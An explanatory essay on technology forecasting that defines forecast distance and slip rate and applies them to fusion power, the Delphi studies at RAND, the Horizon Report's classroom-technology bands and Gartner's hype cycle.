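# Why some technologies stay perpetually a few years away in trend reports

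## What it means for a technology to stay a few years away

Some technologies stay the same number of years away for decades. Forecasters predict that one will arrive in five years, or in thirty, and when most of that time has passed, the next forecast gives the same number. The best-known example is controlled nuclear fusion, the attempt to generate electricity from the kind of reaction that powers the sun. Most people know it from the joke that fusion is 30 years away and always will be.

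The earliest example in Barry Popik's *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*, an online history of the phrase, comes from *Business Week* in 1990. Robert L. Park, a physicist at the University of Maryland, told the magazine that people had "been saying" it, which suggests the line was already in circulation, and added that the figure now looked more like 60. *U.S. News & World Report* printed a variant in 1991, in which fusion is the energy source of the future and always will be. Both are modeled on an older quip about Brazil, the country of the future. The number in the fusion joke has varied, and it is 40 in ITER's *God's big fix—reloaded*, an interview on the website of the international fusion project in France.

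The joke that fusion is thirty years away and always will be is more about forecasts than about fusion. The first half is an ordinary prediction, and the second means that anyone who asks, in any year, gets the same answer. Anyone with the old documents can check whether that was true in the past, but saying it will stay true is an extrapolation. Neither half implies that fusion is impossible.

### Where the dates come from

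Many such dates reach the public through trend reports, often annual, that list emerging technologies and estimate how soon each will matter. Research institutes and expert panels write some of these, such as the Horizon Report, which covered schools and universities. Commercial analyst firms write many more. In September 2025, for instance, Gartner (2025), which advises businesses on information technology, published its yearly chart of emerging technologies, including AI agents, "machine customers" and programmable money.

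Selling this kind of forecast is a fairly new trade. Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, date its beginnings to the 1980s, when a few large consultancies began selling information about new computer systems, and count hundreds of specialist firms by the time they wrote. They also observed an English council, which they call Melchester, as it chose software to manage its dealings with residents. The council asked Gartner about the supplier it favoured. Nobody at Gartner had heard of the company, and an analyst wrote that the proposal was not necessarily in the council's best interests. A second analyst then met the supplier, was impressed, and advised the council not to read too much into the first reply. The council dropped the supplier anyway. The case concerned a supplier's standing rather than a forecast date, but it gives some idea of how heavily a buyer may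 rely on an analyst's word.

Governments act on forecasts too. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, noted that predictions twenty or even fifty years ahead already shaped decisions on defence and urban renewal, "for better or for worse", and concluded that somebody should at least collect the guesses systematically. They did this at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, using the Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer (1963) had described in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*.

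Delphi is a way of getting a group forecast without putting the group in a room. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. They sorted participants into six panels and sent each panel four questionnaires, about two months apart. The science panel first proposed breakthroughs it considered both needed and feasible within fifty years. In the next round, each member spread probabilities over a set of future periods for every item, and the researchers used these to calculate the year by which that member gave the event an even chance. They reported the panel's opinions back to its members, asked those who disagreed with the majority for their reasons, circulated the reasons, and asked for estimates again. For chemical correction of hereditary defects, the median answer began at 1993 and settled at 2000, while the span covering the middle half of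 the answers shrank from 51 years to 20.

*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists this sort of convergence as the usual result of the method's three features, which are anonymous answers, controlled feedback between rounds and a statistical summary as the group's answer. But a panel can converge on a wrong date. Gordon and Helmer granted that the feedback itself exerts mild social pressure, and a decade later another RAND report, *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), called the conventional form of the method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. A Delphi date is best read as an orderly record of what some informed people thought in a given year, which makes it useful for tracking how predictions move.

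### Forecast distance and slip rate

Two quantities turn the joke into something measurable. The *forecast distance* is the number of years between the day someone makes a forecast and the arrival date it gives. The *slip rate* is how far the predicted date moves for each year that passes:

slip rate = (later predicted date − earlier predicted date) ÷ (years between the two forecasts)

In an invented example, a magazine publishes a trend report in 2010, 2012 and 2014, and each report gives an arrival date for the same three technologies.

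| Report | Technology A | Technology B | Technology C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2015 (5 years away) | 2015 (5 years away) | 2015 (5 years away) |
| 2012 | 2017 (5 years away) | 2016 (4 years away) | 2015 (3 years away) |
| 2014 | 2019 (5 years away) | 2017 (3 years away) | 2015 (1 year away) |
| Slip rate | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 | 0 ÷ 4 = 0 |

Technology C is on schedule. Technology A always stays the same number of years away, like fusion power in the joke. Technology B is late but getting closer. Its forecast date slips by half a year every calendar year, so if that pace continues, B will take ten years to cover a distance of five and will arrive in 2020. In general, the wait is the forecast distance divided by (1 − slip rate), where the slip rate is the number of years the forecast date moves back per calendar year. As the slip rate approaches 1, the wait grows without limit.

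The slip rate can also fall outside that range. It is negative when forecasters pull a date forward, and above 1 when the expected wait grows, as Park's remark about 60 years implied. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, recalls from sixty years in plasma physics that the reactor was 10 years away when the research programmes were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20 years old, and so on. On that pattern, the date moves back two decades every decade, a slip rate of 2. That figure is an impression, because Turchi is remembering briefings rather than tabulating them.

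The James Webb Space Telescope has a better-documented series. In 1997 its planned launch year was 2007, and by the middle of 2018 it was 2021. The date had moved 14 years in 21, a slip rate of two-thirds. The xkcd cartoon *JWST Delays* fitted a line to the successive dates and projected a launch in late 2026. The telescope launched on 25 December 2021, about five years earlier. Data in *2014*, the page about the cartoon on the reader-written site Explain xkcd (2014 is the cartoon's number), show that the slip rate varied widely. Between 2008 and 2011 the launch year moved from 2014 to 2018, a rate of about 1.3. Over the last three and a half years before launch the date moved by only nine months, a rate of about 0.2. A slip rate therefore describes only the period it was measured over, and a forecaster who treats it as constant can be wrong by five years.

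Project managers already keep this kind of record. Oracle's *Milestones Slip Chart* plots how each task's estimated finish date moves from one status update to the next. Readers of trend reports generally have to assemble the equivalent from back issues, and broad date ranges can hide a slip. Gartner (2026) sorts technologies by the time they need to become mainstream: under two years, two to five, five to ten, or more than ten. If a technology is in the two-to-five-year band in 2014 and again in 2016, the predicted ranges are 2016 to 2019 and 2018 to 2021. An unchanged prediction of 2018 fits both, so the slip rate could be zero. If the technology is in the same band again in 2018, the range is 2020 to 2023, and the predicted date must have moved by at least a year since 2014.

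### What counts as arriving

The calculations above depend on agreement about what counts as arrival. For a telescope, launch is a fairly clear point of arrival. Most technologies have no such moment, so a forecast about them needs an *arrival threshold*, a stated event or level of use that counts as arrival. Gordon and Helmer counted asking for a specific date for things that were bound to develop gradually among their own mistakes. Their science panel forecast "controlled thermo-nuclear power" for 1986, but the phrase could mean a successful experiment or a power station with paying customers.

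The researchers also found that the forecast changed when they defined a threshold more precisely. An early item for the automation panel had computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on Earth. They replaced it with a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and the panel's median was 1995. They then specified that "comprehends" meant only the ability to answer questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the range of the middle half of the answers fell from 40 years to 16. Some of that may be the ordinary convergence between rounds. Still, the predicted date moved five years within a few months, even though no such machine had been built in the meantime.

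A threshold can concern either *capability*, meaning what a technology can be shown to do, or *adoption*, meaning how widely people ordinarily use it. Some items in the RAND questionnaires make this distinction. One concerns the feasibility "(not necessarily acceptance)" of correcting hereditary defects, and another concerns drugs for changing personality in "widespread and socially widely accepted use". The population panel's answers suggest that adoption is harder to predict than capability. Its members agreed far more closely on when birth control would become available than on how widely people would accept it, and from the spread of the answers Gordon and Helmer inferred that acceptance was the least predictable of the main influences on population growth. AI agents, software that carries out tasks of several steps with little supervision, are a current example. They are already on sale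 and in use, yet in Gartner's figures from April 2026 only 17% of organisations had deployed them, while another 42% planned to within twelve months. Someone who says that agents have arrived and someone who says that they are a year away may both be right, the first about capability and the second about adoption.

When a predicted date has passed and people say that the technology "hasn't arrived", the phrase can stand for four different histories.

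The technology may have failed. Gordon and Helmer's composite picture of the year 2000 includes a universal language that would evolve from automated communication, but no such language has appeared.

A technology that stays a few years away may eventually arrive. Until it does, it looks much the same to outsiders as one that has failed. Turchi remembers engineers telling the 30-years-away joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

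A technology may also have arrived in a narrower form than the forecast described. Pollock and Williams describe a conference at which a Gartner analyst reread his 1996 forecasts to an audience of more than 200, about ten years after making them. He had predicted that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. When he asked who thought this had happened, very few people raised their hands. A few more did when he asked who had a large share of courses mixing online and classroom teaching. Whether those courses make the forecast correct depends on what "mainstream" meant in 1996, which his slide did not define.

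Finally, the technology may have arrived under another name. The RAND automation panel forecast a "direct link from stores to banks to check credit and to record transactions". Shoppers use one whenever they pay by card, but hardly anyone thinks of it as a forecast come true. The science panel's central data storage facility, with wide access for information retrieval, is more debatable, because the web does that job but isn't central. Renaming can also make a technology seem more widespread than it is. Gartner complains of "agent washing", in which vendors relabel older automation tools as platforms for AI agents.

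### One missed date and a series of them

Even with a clear threshold, a single missed date is weak evidence against a forecaster. The RAND dates were even-chance dates, so about half of the events should have come late even if the panels judged perfectly. The panels were also openly unsure. The middle half of their answers spanned, on average, about as many years as the forecast distance, so for an event 20 years off the range was roughly 13 to 33 years. When Gordon and Helmer asked for the year by which people felt 90% confident, it was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-chance year. By that ratio, the panel's even-chance date of 1986 for fusion power corresponds to a 90% date of around 2004. The lack of fusion power in 1987 was therefore almost no evidence of a poor forecast, though its lack in 2005 was stronger evidence.

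A series of missed dates is more telling. If a source gives a date by which a technology has an even chance of arriving, and gives a new one each time the date passes, sound judgement would produce three misses in a row with a probability of one in eight. This calculation requires each new forecast to come after the previous date has passed, because an annual report that keeps a technology five years away will record one long delay as about five separate misses. It also requires that the case was not chosen for its misses. Among a hundred technologies with sound forecasts, twelve or thirteen would show three misses by luck alone, and those are the ones people would joke about. Repeating the same distance can also sometimes be right, when the forecaster has learned nothing new except that the technology has not yet arrived.

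It also matters that the series comes from one source. If a physicist says 30 years in 1970 and a journalist says 30 years in 2000, they may have had different machines in mind, in which case the slip rate between their forecasts is meaningless. Using one publication with a consistent method and wording removes much of this problem, but not all of it, since the membership of the RAND panels changed noticeably even between questionnaires a couple of months apart. The alternative is to check many forecasts at once instead of following one technology. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) set out to do this with at least 400 forecasts, comparing methods, time frames and subject areas. Such a study, called a *retrospective*, can show how often long-range forecasters are right in general, but a reader still needs the successive forecasts for one technology to see whether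 its date keeps moving away.

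## The Horizon Report and classroom technologies

From 2004 to 2019, the panels behind the Horizon Report made forecasts about classroom technology every year in nearly the same form. They named six technologies they expected to matter soon in universities and sorted them by "time-to-adoption horizon": two at one year or less, two at two to three years, and two at four to five. The New Media Consortium (NMC), a non-profit based in Texas, ran the project. The reports had more than half a million downloads in a typical year. Grussendorf (2018), in *A critical assessment of the NMC Horizon reports project*, notes that many bloggers on learning technology summarised each edition as it came out.

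AACE's *Que sera, sera?* recounts that NMC published a single annual Horizon Report until 2009, when it added one for schools. In 2015 the school panel put adaptive learning, software that adjusts lessons to each student's progress, two to three years away (NMC, 2015), while the university panel put it four to five years away, according to the summary in EDUCAUSE's *2015 Horizon Report* (2015). Both could have been right, because schools and universities buy different products at different speeds. But a reader who took one date from each edition could mistake the difference for a delay.

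NMC closed suddenly in December 2017. EDUCAUSE, an American association for information technology in higher education, had worked on the report since 2006. It bought the rights and published the university edition from 2018 on.

### How the panel chose

The *EDUCAUSE Horizon Report* (Alexander, Ashford-Rowe and colleagues, 2019), the last edition to use the bands, gives the fullest account of the method. EDUCAUSE first asked the most engaged members of the previous year's panel to return, then opened nominations for new ones. It looked for people who had tried out new educational technology, published on it or advised a campus about it, as well as developers, vendors and entrepreneurs. The 98 members of the 2019 panel included people from Smart Sparrow, which sold adaptive learning software, and EON Reality, which sold virtual reality.

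A panel picked this way probably leans towards people who like new technology, since someone who has lost interest in it is unlikely to be among last year's most engaged members. It is harder to show that the vendors on the panel got the results they wanted. Smart Sparrow had a seat in 2019, the year the panel dropped adaptive learning.

Members started by reading press clippings, research reports, essays and blogs, and added items of their own. In the first year the sources also included Gartner's hype cycles, according to the *2004 Horizon Report* (2004). A technology's appearance in both publications therefore did not necessarily reflect two independent opinions.

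The voting used a modified Delphi method. Members ranked the candidates with several votes that could be weighted differently, and placed each technology in a band according to when they expected it to enter mainstream use. The organisers defined "mainstream" as about 20% of institutions adopting the technology within the period. They took that figure from the business writer Geoffrey Moore, who treated it as the critical mass a technology needs for a chance of broad use. The twelve leading technologies, four in each band, went forward for more research, and a second vote cut them to six.

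The Horizon Report gives less information than Gordon and Helmer's median dates and ranges. It shows a time band but not how many members disagreed with it.

The 20% mark at least defines when a technology has arrived, which most trend reports fail to do. But the same edition describes the bands as the time until "widespread adoption", and few people would call one institution in five widespread. The threshold also leaves open what counts as adoption. According to EDUCAUSE's 2019 figures, only 2% of institutions had deployed digital microcredentials, such as online badges, throughout the institution, while another 29% were expanding or planning their use. Depending on the definition, between 2% and 31% of institutions had adopted them, so microcredentials could fall on either side of the 20% threshold.

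### What a list of near things leaves out

Alexander and colleagues give the usual reasons why a technology was not selected. Often the panel agreed that it was already in widespread use. In other cases, members concluded that it was more than five years away or could not find enough credible projects. These rules are sensible for a report about the next five years, but they have a side effect.

Even if the Horizon Report's panel never made a mistake, its list would give the impression that everything is always a few years away, because the list leaves out technologies that have already arrived and those that are still remote. For example, a technology that will reach the mainstream at the end of 2015 would be too far off to list in 2009. It would enter the farthest band in 2010 or 2011, move to the middle band around 2013, reach the nearest band in 2015, and then leave the list because it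 had arrived. Someone who opened an edition from any year would find six technologies that were nearly here.

The Horizon Report has no band for technologies more than five years away. If the panel mistakenly lists one that is really fifteen years off and realises this the next year, the technology drops off the list. If members do not notice the mistake, it stays, perhaps in the same band. The list can therefore show a technology staying the same distance away for years, but it omits any that members decide have moved more than five years away. Slip rates calculated from the surviving entries will miss some of the worst cases.

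Stalled technologies also take up more than their share of the list because they stay on it longer. Suppose the panel adds two technologies every year, one that comes into wide use and leaves the list after five years, and one that stalls and is dropped after ten. After a decade, the list holds five of the first kind and ten of the second, so two-thirds of its entries are stalled even though half of the panel's choices were good. These numbers are only an illustration, since the real list had six places, and a panel that tires of familiar names will remove stalled entries sooner.

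Allowing exactly two topics in each band may also have changed some dates. For the 2005 edition, a draft shortlist (NMC, 2004) had four topics in the farthest band: knowledge webs, social networking, gaming and augmented reality, which overlays digital images on a view of the physical world. *Technologies to Watch in Higher Education* (Carliner, 2010), which sets out the first seven years of forecasts, includes the published list. In that list, the organisers had merged social networking with knowledge webs, and augmented reality with context-aware computing, a topic from the middle band. Gaming had moved to two to three years. The panel may have had good reasons to bring gaming two years closer in a few months, but the farthest band had room for only two of the four topics.

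Nicole Weber, a panel member and director of learning technology at the University of Wisconsin–Whitewater, describes something similar in the 2019 edition, where she suggests two possible reasons why adaptive learning had dropped off the list. The first is that the panel had to vote on it as a near-term development, because it was presented to them in that category, and members did not believe the date. If so, they dropped it from the list altogether because they thought it was further away. The second is that it had been around for years without much progress and was in danger of going stale.

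Audrey Watters, a writer on the history of education technology, spent several years trying to find out why technologies dropped out of the reports. On her site Hack Education (2015) she complained that the organisers never revisited earlier forecasts, and she began copying the old lists out of their PDFs so that people could compare them. One of her examples came from the school edition, whose 2015 panel put digital badges four to five years away. Badges were missing in 2016 and 2017, which could mean either that they had become ordinary or that people had lost interest. Another example was online learning, which was listed as a year or less away in 2016 and was missing in 2017, although Hack Education (2017) pointed out that about 40% of American high schools offered no online classes.

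That last figure also supports the opposite reading. If 40% of high schools offered no online classes, about 60% offered some, three times the 20% that counted as mainstream in the university edition. If the school panel used the same threshold, online learning was mainstream well before 2016, and the mistake was calling it a year away. Watters evidently had a higher threshold in mind. The panel did not explain why online learning left the list, so either reading is possible.

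### Slip rates in the university edition

The table gives slip rates for eight technologies that the university panels dated at least twice. The predicted date is the middle of each band, so "two to three years" in 2011 becomes the middle of the 2013–2014 range. Because each band is a year wide, the true movement could be up to a year more or less than calculated, and the last column allows for this.

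| Technology | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Slip rate | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 2011: 2–3 years | 2014: 2–3 years | 3 ÷ 3 = 1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Augmented, later mixed, reality | 2010: 2–3 years | 2019: 2–3 years | 9 ÷ 9 = 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Gesture-based computing, later natural user interfaces | 2010: 4–5 years | 2017: 4–5 years | 7 ÷ 7 = 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Smart objects, later the Internet of Things | 2009: 4–5 years | 2017: 2–3 years | 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 | 0.6 to 0.9 |
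| Adaptive learning | 2015: 4–5 years | 2018: 2–3 years | 1 ÷ 3 = 0.3 | 0 to 0.7 |
| Makerspaces | 2015: 2–3 years | 2018: 1 year or less | 1 ÷ 3 = 0.3 | 0 to 0.7 |
| Learning analytics | 2011: 4–5 years | 2016: 1 year or less | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2017: 4–5 years | 2019: 2–3 years | 0 ÷ 2 = 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

The rows are not a random sample, because a slip rate requires two dated mentions and many technologies had only one. HSLS's *Eyes on the Horizon*, a library newsletter article, mentions grassroots video, data mashups and cloud computing, which panels named once in 2008 or 2009 and never again, presumably because people were already using them. Three rows also depend on treating a renamed topic as the same one.

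Games are the clearest case of a technology whose predicted date never got closer. Hack Education (2011) lists game-based learning at two to three years in that year's university edition, and panels kept games in that band in 2012, 2013 and 2014. The 2015 edition left them out. Educational gaming was also at two to three years in 2005, so the predicted date moved back nine years in nine years, a slip rate of 1. The entries between 2005 and 2011 were uneven, since the 2007 panel put multiplayer educational games at four to five years and the next three panels left games out. The school panels followed a similar course. They named games in 2011, 2012 and 2014, and THE Journal's *Ed Tech Trends* (2011) also lists the 2011 entry at two to three years.

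Mixed reality, which covers virtual reality, augmented reality and blends of the two, has the longest series of forecasts. Augmented reality was forecast to be two to three years away in both 2010 and 2011. The 2016 panel put augmented and virtual reality at two to three years, the 2017 panel omitted them, and EDUCAUSE's *2018 NMC Horizon Report* (2018) lists mixed reality at four to five. The predicted date therefore moved four years later between 2016 and 2018, a slip rate of 2, the same as in Turchi's recollection of fusion briefings. In 2019 the forecast for mixed reality returned to two to three years.

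The expected date for adaptive learning moved even more, though its slip rate in the table looks modest. The 2015 panel put it four to five years away, the 2016 and 2017 panels one year or less, and the 2018 panel two to three years. The year-by-year slip rates are −3, 1 and 3, which add up to one year of movement in three, because the 2015 and 2018 panels nearly agreed on the date and the two in between were far more optimistic. Part of the jump in 2016 came from a change of topic, as that year's panel combined adaptive learning with learning analytics, the use of data on students to predict and improve their results. Looking back, Weber thought the 2018 date was the most plausible.

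The forecasts for learning analytics look much better, at least in the university edition. The 2011 report placed it four to five years away, and the 2016 report placed it one year or less away, almost exactly on schedule. But panels still placed it a year or less away in 2018 and 2019. The school edition never placed it that close.

Mobile technology was the worst case of a technology stuck in the nearest band. According to Hack Education, mobile devices had been one to three years from widespread adoption since 2006. The 2019 panel again put mobile learning at a year or less, though the same report said that 95% of American undergraduates owned a smartphone. The report explained that mobile learning was no longer mainly about apps, and that doing it well took so much effort that it was still at an early stage of adoption. The forecast was now about better uses for the phones students already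 owned.

NMC defended repeats of this kind. The 2017 school edition says that recurring topics represent only the broad strokes of change, and that "mobile and online learning today are not what they were yesterday". This defence has some merit, because a 2006 phone and a 2019 phone are different teaching tools, and a panel can reasonably forecast the uptake of the new one. But if a topic's meaning can change each year, its predicted date can also move without any forecast counting as wrong. The defence works only if the forecasters state what has changed and where the threshold now lies.

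Some technologies did move closer on schedule. The school edition put 3D printing four to five years away in 2013 and two to three years away in 2015, a slip rate of 0. In 2015 it also listed makerspaces, workshops where students build things with tools such as 3D printers, as a year or less away, so maker technology as a group moved from the farthest band to the nearest. But makerspaces were still listed as a year or less away in 2016 and 2017, so the last step of that progression is less convincing than the first two.

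### The forecasts for artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence is the other technology whose predicted date stayed about the same. The school panels put it four to five years away in 2016 (eSchool News, 2016) and again in 2017. The university panels put it four to five years away in 2017 and two to three years away in 2018 and 2019. Together, these forecasts point to dates between 2020 and 2022.

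ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and students took it up within months, usually without waiting for their institutions. If mass use by students counts as arrival, the panels' forecasts were a year or two too early, which is good for forecasts made three to six years ahead. Their accuracy is less clear if an institution has to adopt the technology, since a university with an automated enrolment assistant could have counted as an adopter before 2020.

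The panels' expectations for AI only partly match what happened. The 2019 AI chapter describes an app that reminds students about unfinished assignments, a tool that answers applicants' questions and software that monitors skills such as critical thinking. These are mostly systems that a university buys and uses with its students. A separate chapter on virtual assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which the 2019 panel put four to five years away, in 2023 to 2024, is a closer match. The uses it predicts, "research, tutoring, writing, and editing", describe quite well what students did with chatbots in those years.

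This forecast's apparent accuracy does not prove that the method worked. The panel gave blockchain the same date in the same year, and the report already raised the possibility that blockchain's legacy might be the ideas it inspired rather than its own adoption. News may also have influenced when AI first appeared. School panels first named it in 2016, citing the victory that March of Google's AlphaGo program over a champion at the board game Go. That victory was little evidence about classrooms, and the forecast may have come out about right for reasons the panel did not have.

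### Scoring the forecasts by counting papers

Martin, Diaz and colleagues (2011), in *New technology trends in education*, were the first to check how the Horizon Report's forecasts did as a whole, using seven years of reports from 2004 on. They grouped similar forecasts into larger trends and counted publications on each, reasoning that a technology that affects education will show up in education research. By this measure, about 37% of the individual forecasts came true on time or slightly late. The social web and mobile devices had done best. They also forecast that video games would have a bigger effect after 2010.

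Martin, Lopez-Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of New Technology Trends in Education*, repeated the exercise for the university editions of 2010 to 2015. They added Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a term, to counts from Google Scholar and Web of Science. The search volumes were of little help once they were narrowed to education. The earlier team had also looked for a link between the forecasts and technology sales but found none, because schools and universities buy too little to influence the wider market.

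Other researchers later applied the 2011 method to the school editions of 2011 to 2017. Those seven reports contain 42 forecasts. The researchers sorted 30 of them into six themes, such as mobile technology and games, and put the rest in a group of their own. They then searched Google Scholar for papers from each year between 2011 and 2018 with the relevant keywords and the word "learning" or "education" in the title, running every search three times on separate days and computers. Since the total number of education papers changes from year to year, they weighted the counts:

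weight for a year = average number of education papers per year ÷ number of education papers in that year

A paper from a year with twice the average output counts half as much as one from an average year. By this measure, 41% of the forecasts were judged accurate or merely delayed, and many of the others were classed as overestimates.

The 37% and 41% figures come from different material, because the school edition began only in 2009 and most of what Martin and colleagues scored in 2011 came from the general edition. Their closeness is therefore weak evidence of whether the panels improved. Neither figure has a baseline, such as the score of someone who simply listed whatever was popular that year.

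Paper counts are also a weak test of adoption, because a research paper is better evidence that a technology can do something in a classroom than that ordinary classrooms have it. Weighted publications on games rose 255% between 2011 and 2018, and only mobile technology had more papers. Because the school edition stopped naming games after 2014, the researchers concluded that the panels had badly underestimated their continuing effect. They also noted that the predicted impact of games had stayed two to three years away throughout, and that classrooms were taking longer than the early reports predicted. Bryan Alexander, a futurist and co-author of the 2019 edition, looked at universities over nearly the same years and concluded that the excitement had faded, leaving games as a niche tool in a handful of classes. These findings are easiest to reconcile if scholars were writing more about games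 while most teachers were not using them.

The number of papers on all six themes increased, by at least 255% between 2011 and 2018 for five of them and by 841% between 2015 and 2018 for AI, which still had the fewest, so a forecast that any of them would grow could hardly fail. The panels also read research reports before they voted, so a count of later research partly measures whether they had noticed a trend that was already under way. The researchers who used the measure on the school editions acknowledged that it was an imperfect substitute for seeing what happens in classrooms, but they used it because data on what schools buy are mostly unobtainable or cover only particular regions.

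### Explanations from critics and panel members

Stephen Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning, reached a harsher verdict in 2015 after comparing six years of university forecasts. He counted one major success, learning analytics, and called games, augmented reality and gesture-based computing failures. He described open content, e-books and mobile devices as last-minute predictions of things that had already happened, and mass online courses, makerspaces and the flipped classroom as fads. He also noted that "bring your own device" entered the 2015 list at one year or less from adoption, though it had not appeared in any of the earlier years.

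The panels' foresight can be tested without data on adoption. If panels can see five years ahead, most technologies in the nearest band should have passed through the farther ones first. Some did, such as e-books, which moved from two to three years in 2010 to one year or less in 2011. But Carliner's list shows that cloud computing in 2009 and open content in 2010 went straight into the nearest band. Downes explained this by saying that the method "sways in the breeze", meaning that it follows the popular press and marketing campaigns. The panel's reading list of press clippings and blogs makes his explanation plausible.

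Watters thought predictions are nearly always wrong somehow, and she was more bothered by how people used them. In her view, the reports encouraged schools to buy products to prepare for one particular future and presented that future as inevitable. She pointed out that mindSpark Learning, which sponsored the 2017 school edition, offered teachers workshops in robotics, virtual reality and makerspaces, all of which featured in the report. She said she was not claiming that the sponsor had put them there. One could raise the same question about the first edition, which the graphics-software company Corel funded and which described scalable vector graphics as a year or less away, though that may also be a coincidence. In 2018 Watters bet that in five, ten or twenty years people would still be predicting that it was all almost here.

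EDUCAUSE answered some of this in 2019 with a section called "Fail or Scale", in which three panel members each looked back at an old forecast. Susan Grajek, a vice president of the association, told Young (2019), in *New 'Horizon Report' Looks Back on What Past Predictions Got Wrong*, that the section responded to a longstanding complaint that the report was too much of a booster for technology. The three essays cover a small sample of some ninety earlier forecasts, but they give details that the bands leave out.

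Alexander wrote about games as a teaching tool. American universities cut budgets after the 2008 financial crash, and their computing departments had little money for an unproven tool. Games are also hard to adopt widely. Peacemaker, a simulation of Israeli–Palestinian politics, suits a class on that subject and almost nothing else, so each teacher has to find, test and introduce a game for each course. Making new games is expensive. Arden, a game about Shakespeare's world, took a grant of $250,000 and covered a small part of the curriculum. Many academics knew little about games or thought them childish, and some came to see gamification, the use of points and levels to motivate people, as a form of manipulation.

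Weber attributed the slow spread of adaptive learning mainly to the investment it needed in time, money and staff. Products were immature, licences were expensive, and a course that lets students move at their own pace is hard to fit into a fifteen-week semester. In a survey by EDUCAUSE's research centre, half of the institutions were watching to see whether adaptive learning would fit their plans. She concluded that it had neither failed nor scaled. Kevin Ashford-Rowe, of Queensland University of Technology, thought mixed reality had been held back by cost, technical complexity and a shortage of people who could design lessons around it. He also cited a journalist's explanation that nobody wants to wear goggles all day, and added that institutions often choose a technology before they have worked out what students should learn from it.

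All three essays are about adoption, which was held back by the price, the training, the lack of material that worked across many courses and the poor fit with how universities already taught. Nobody doubted that the games and headsets themselves worked.

The explanations are reasonable, but most of the obstacles were already visible when the panels made their forecasts. The crash that Alexander puts first happened in 2008, and panels placed games two to three years away every year from 2011 to 2014, when the cuts were already well known. Teachers had always had to choose their own materials, and semesters had long been fifteen weeks. The panels seem to have known about these obstacles and given them too little weight, rather than been surprised by events.

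### The end of the bands

In 2020 EDUCAUSE dropped the Horizon Report's three time-to-adoption bands. In the introduction to *2020 EDUCAUSE Horizon Report, Teaching and Learning Edition*, Brown, McCormack and colleagues (2020) wrote that the bands "implied a prediction precision that the project was unable to achieve". They described the report's track record as "fair to middling" and referred readers to Watters and Downes for opinions on it.

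The new panel started from 130 technologies and practices and voted to narrow them to six. Members then rated each one on its likely effect on learning, its cost, its risks, how receptive teachers would be, and whether it would help or hinder equity. Several of these criteria correspond to obstacles that "Fail or Scale" had identified. The panel also chose fifteen broad trends, and the editors wrote four scenarios for higher education over the following decade, called growth, constraint, collapse and transformation. Brooks (2020), *The 2020 EDUCAUSE Horizon Report Teaching and Learning Edition*, a set of slides by the association's director of research, gave "Forget about predictions" as its first principle.

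For a university deciding what to buy, this is probably an improvement. An estimate that teachers will resist a product is more useful than a date that has been wrong for nine years. Grajek had already argued that the point of looking ahead was to recognise that every choice made today is an implicit bet on the future. But it is still hard to choose well without some idea of how likely a technology is to succeed, and when.

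The 2020 Horizon Report changed its format more than its list of technologies. Adaptive learning returned after a year's absence, and AI, analytics and mixed reality stayed on the list, with mixed reality relabelled XR, for extended reality. The 2018 report had put all four in time-to-adoption bands. The 2020 panel gave them no dates, and the editors attached no probabilities to the report's four scenarios, so later readers cannot calculate a slip rate for any of the technologies.

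## Gartner's hype cycle and its years-to-plateau estimates

EDUCAUSE dropped time bands in 2020, but Gartner, whose charts were on the first Horizon panel's reading list, still uses them in its hype cycle. Gartner introduced this chart in 1995 and now publishes one version for emerging technologies and many for particular fields. Gartner (2026) presented the latest chart for artificial intelligence in October.

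Every version of the hype cycle has the same curve, which shows how expectations of a technology change over time. It climbs steeply, drops almost as steeply, then rises again more gently and levels off. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003), a method paper for Gartner's clients, divides the curve into five stages.

The *technology trigger* is a breakthrough, demonstration or press release that gets a technology noticed, usually before anyone sells a usable product. Publicity then builds to the *peak of inflated expectations*, when many small vendors enter the market but almost no company has adopted the technology. The technology enters the *trough of disillusionment* when early trials fail publicly and the press loses interest. Some vendors close or merge while others keep improving their products. At the start of the *slope of enlightenment*, often well under 5%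 of the potential market uses the technology. Mainstream adoption takes off at the next stage, the *plateau of productivity*.

Gartner marks each technology at one point on the curve. The marker's colour and shape show the *years to plateau*, Gartner's estimate of how long the technology will take to reach the last stage, in one of four bands from under two years to more than ten. A separate marker, "obsolete before plateau", is for technologies that Gartner expects to die out before then. SmartData Collective (2012) explained that Gartner adds these labels because technologies move along the curve at different speeds. According to Linden and Fenn, technologies that die out early are usually replaced by a competitor, as when digital high-definition television replaced the analogue kind.

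Gartner uses the chart to predict both that expectations will follow the curve and when the technology will reach the plateau. Either prediction could be wrong without the other, since a technology could go through all five stages ten years late, or reach the plateau on time without anyone having been excited or disappointed about it. Linden and Fenn were confident about the curve, writing that most technologies would "inevitably" go through overenthusiasm and disillusionment because people react to new technology in much the same way whatever it is. Gartner still offers its clients "a view of how a technology or application will evolve over time".

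The plateau at least has a stated threshold. Linden and Fenn say it starts when a technology reaches about 30% of its target audience, and a later version of the chart, reproduced in *3D printing in the context of Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics education* (Moeck, DeStefano and colleagues, 2020), gives 20% to 30%. But the target audience can change. Linden and Fenn give expert systems and virtual reality as examples of technologies that ended up in niches after the hype of the 1980s promised much more. Reaching 30% of a niche is far easier than reaching 30% of all companies, so a technology could reach the plateau and still fall well short of what people first expected.

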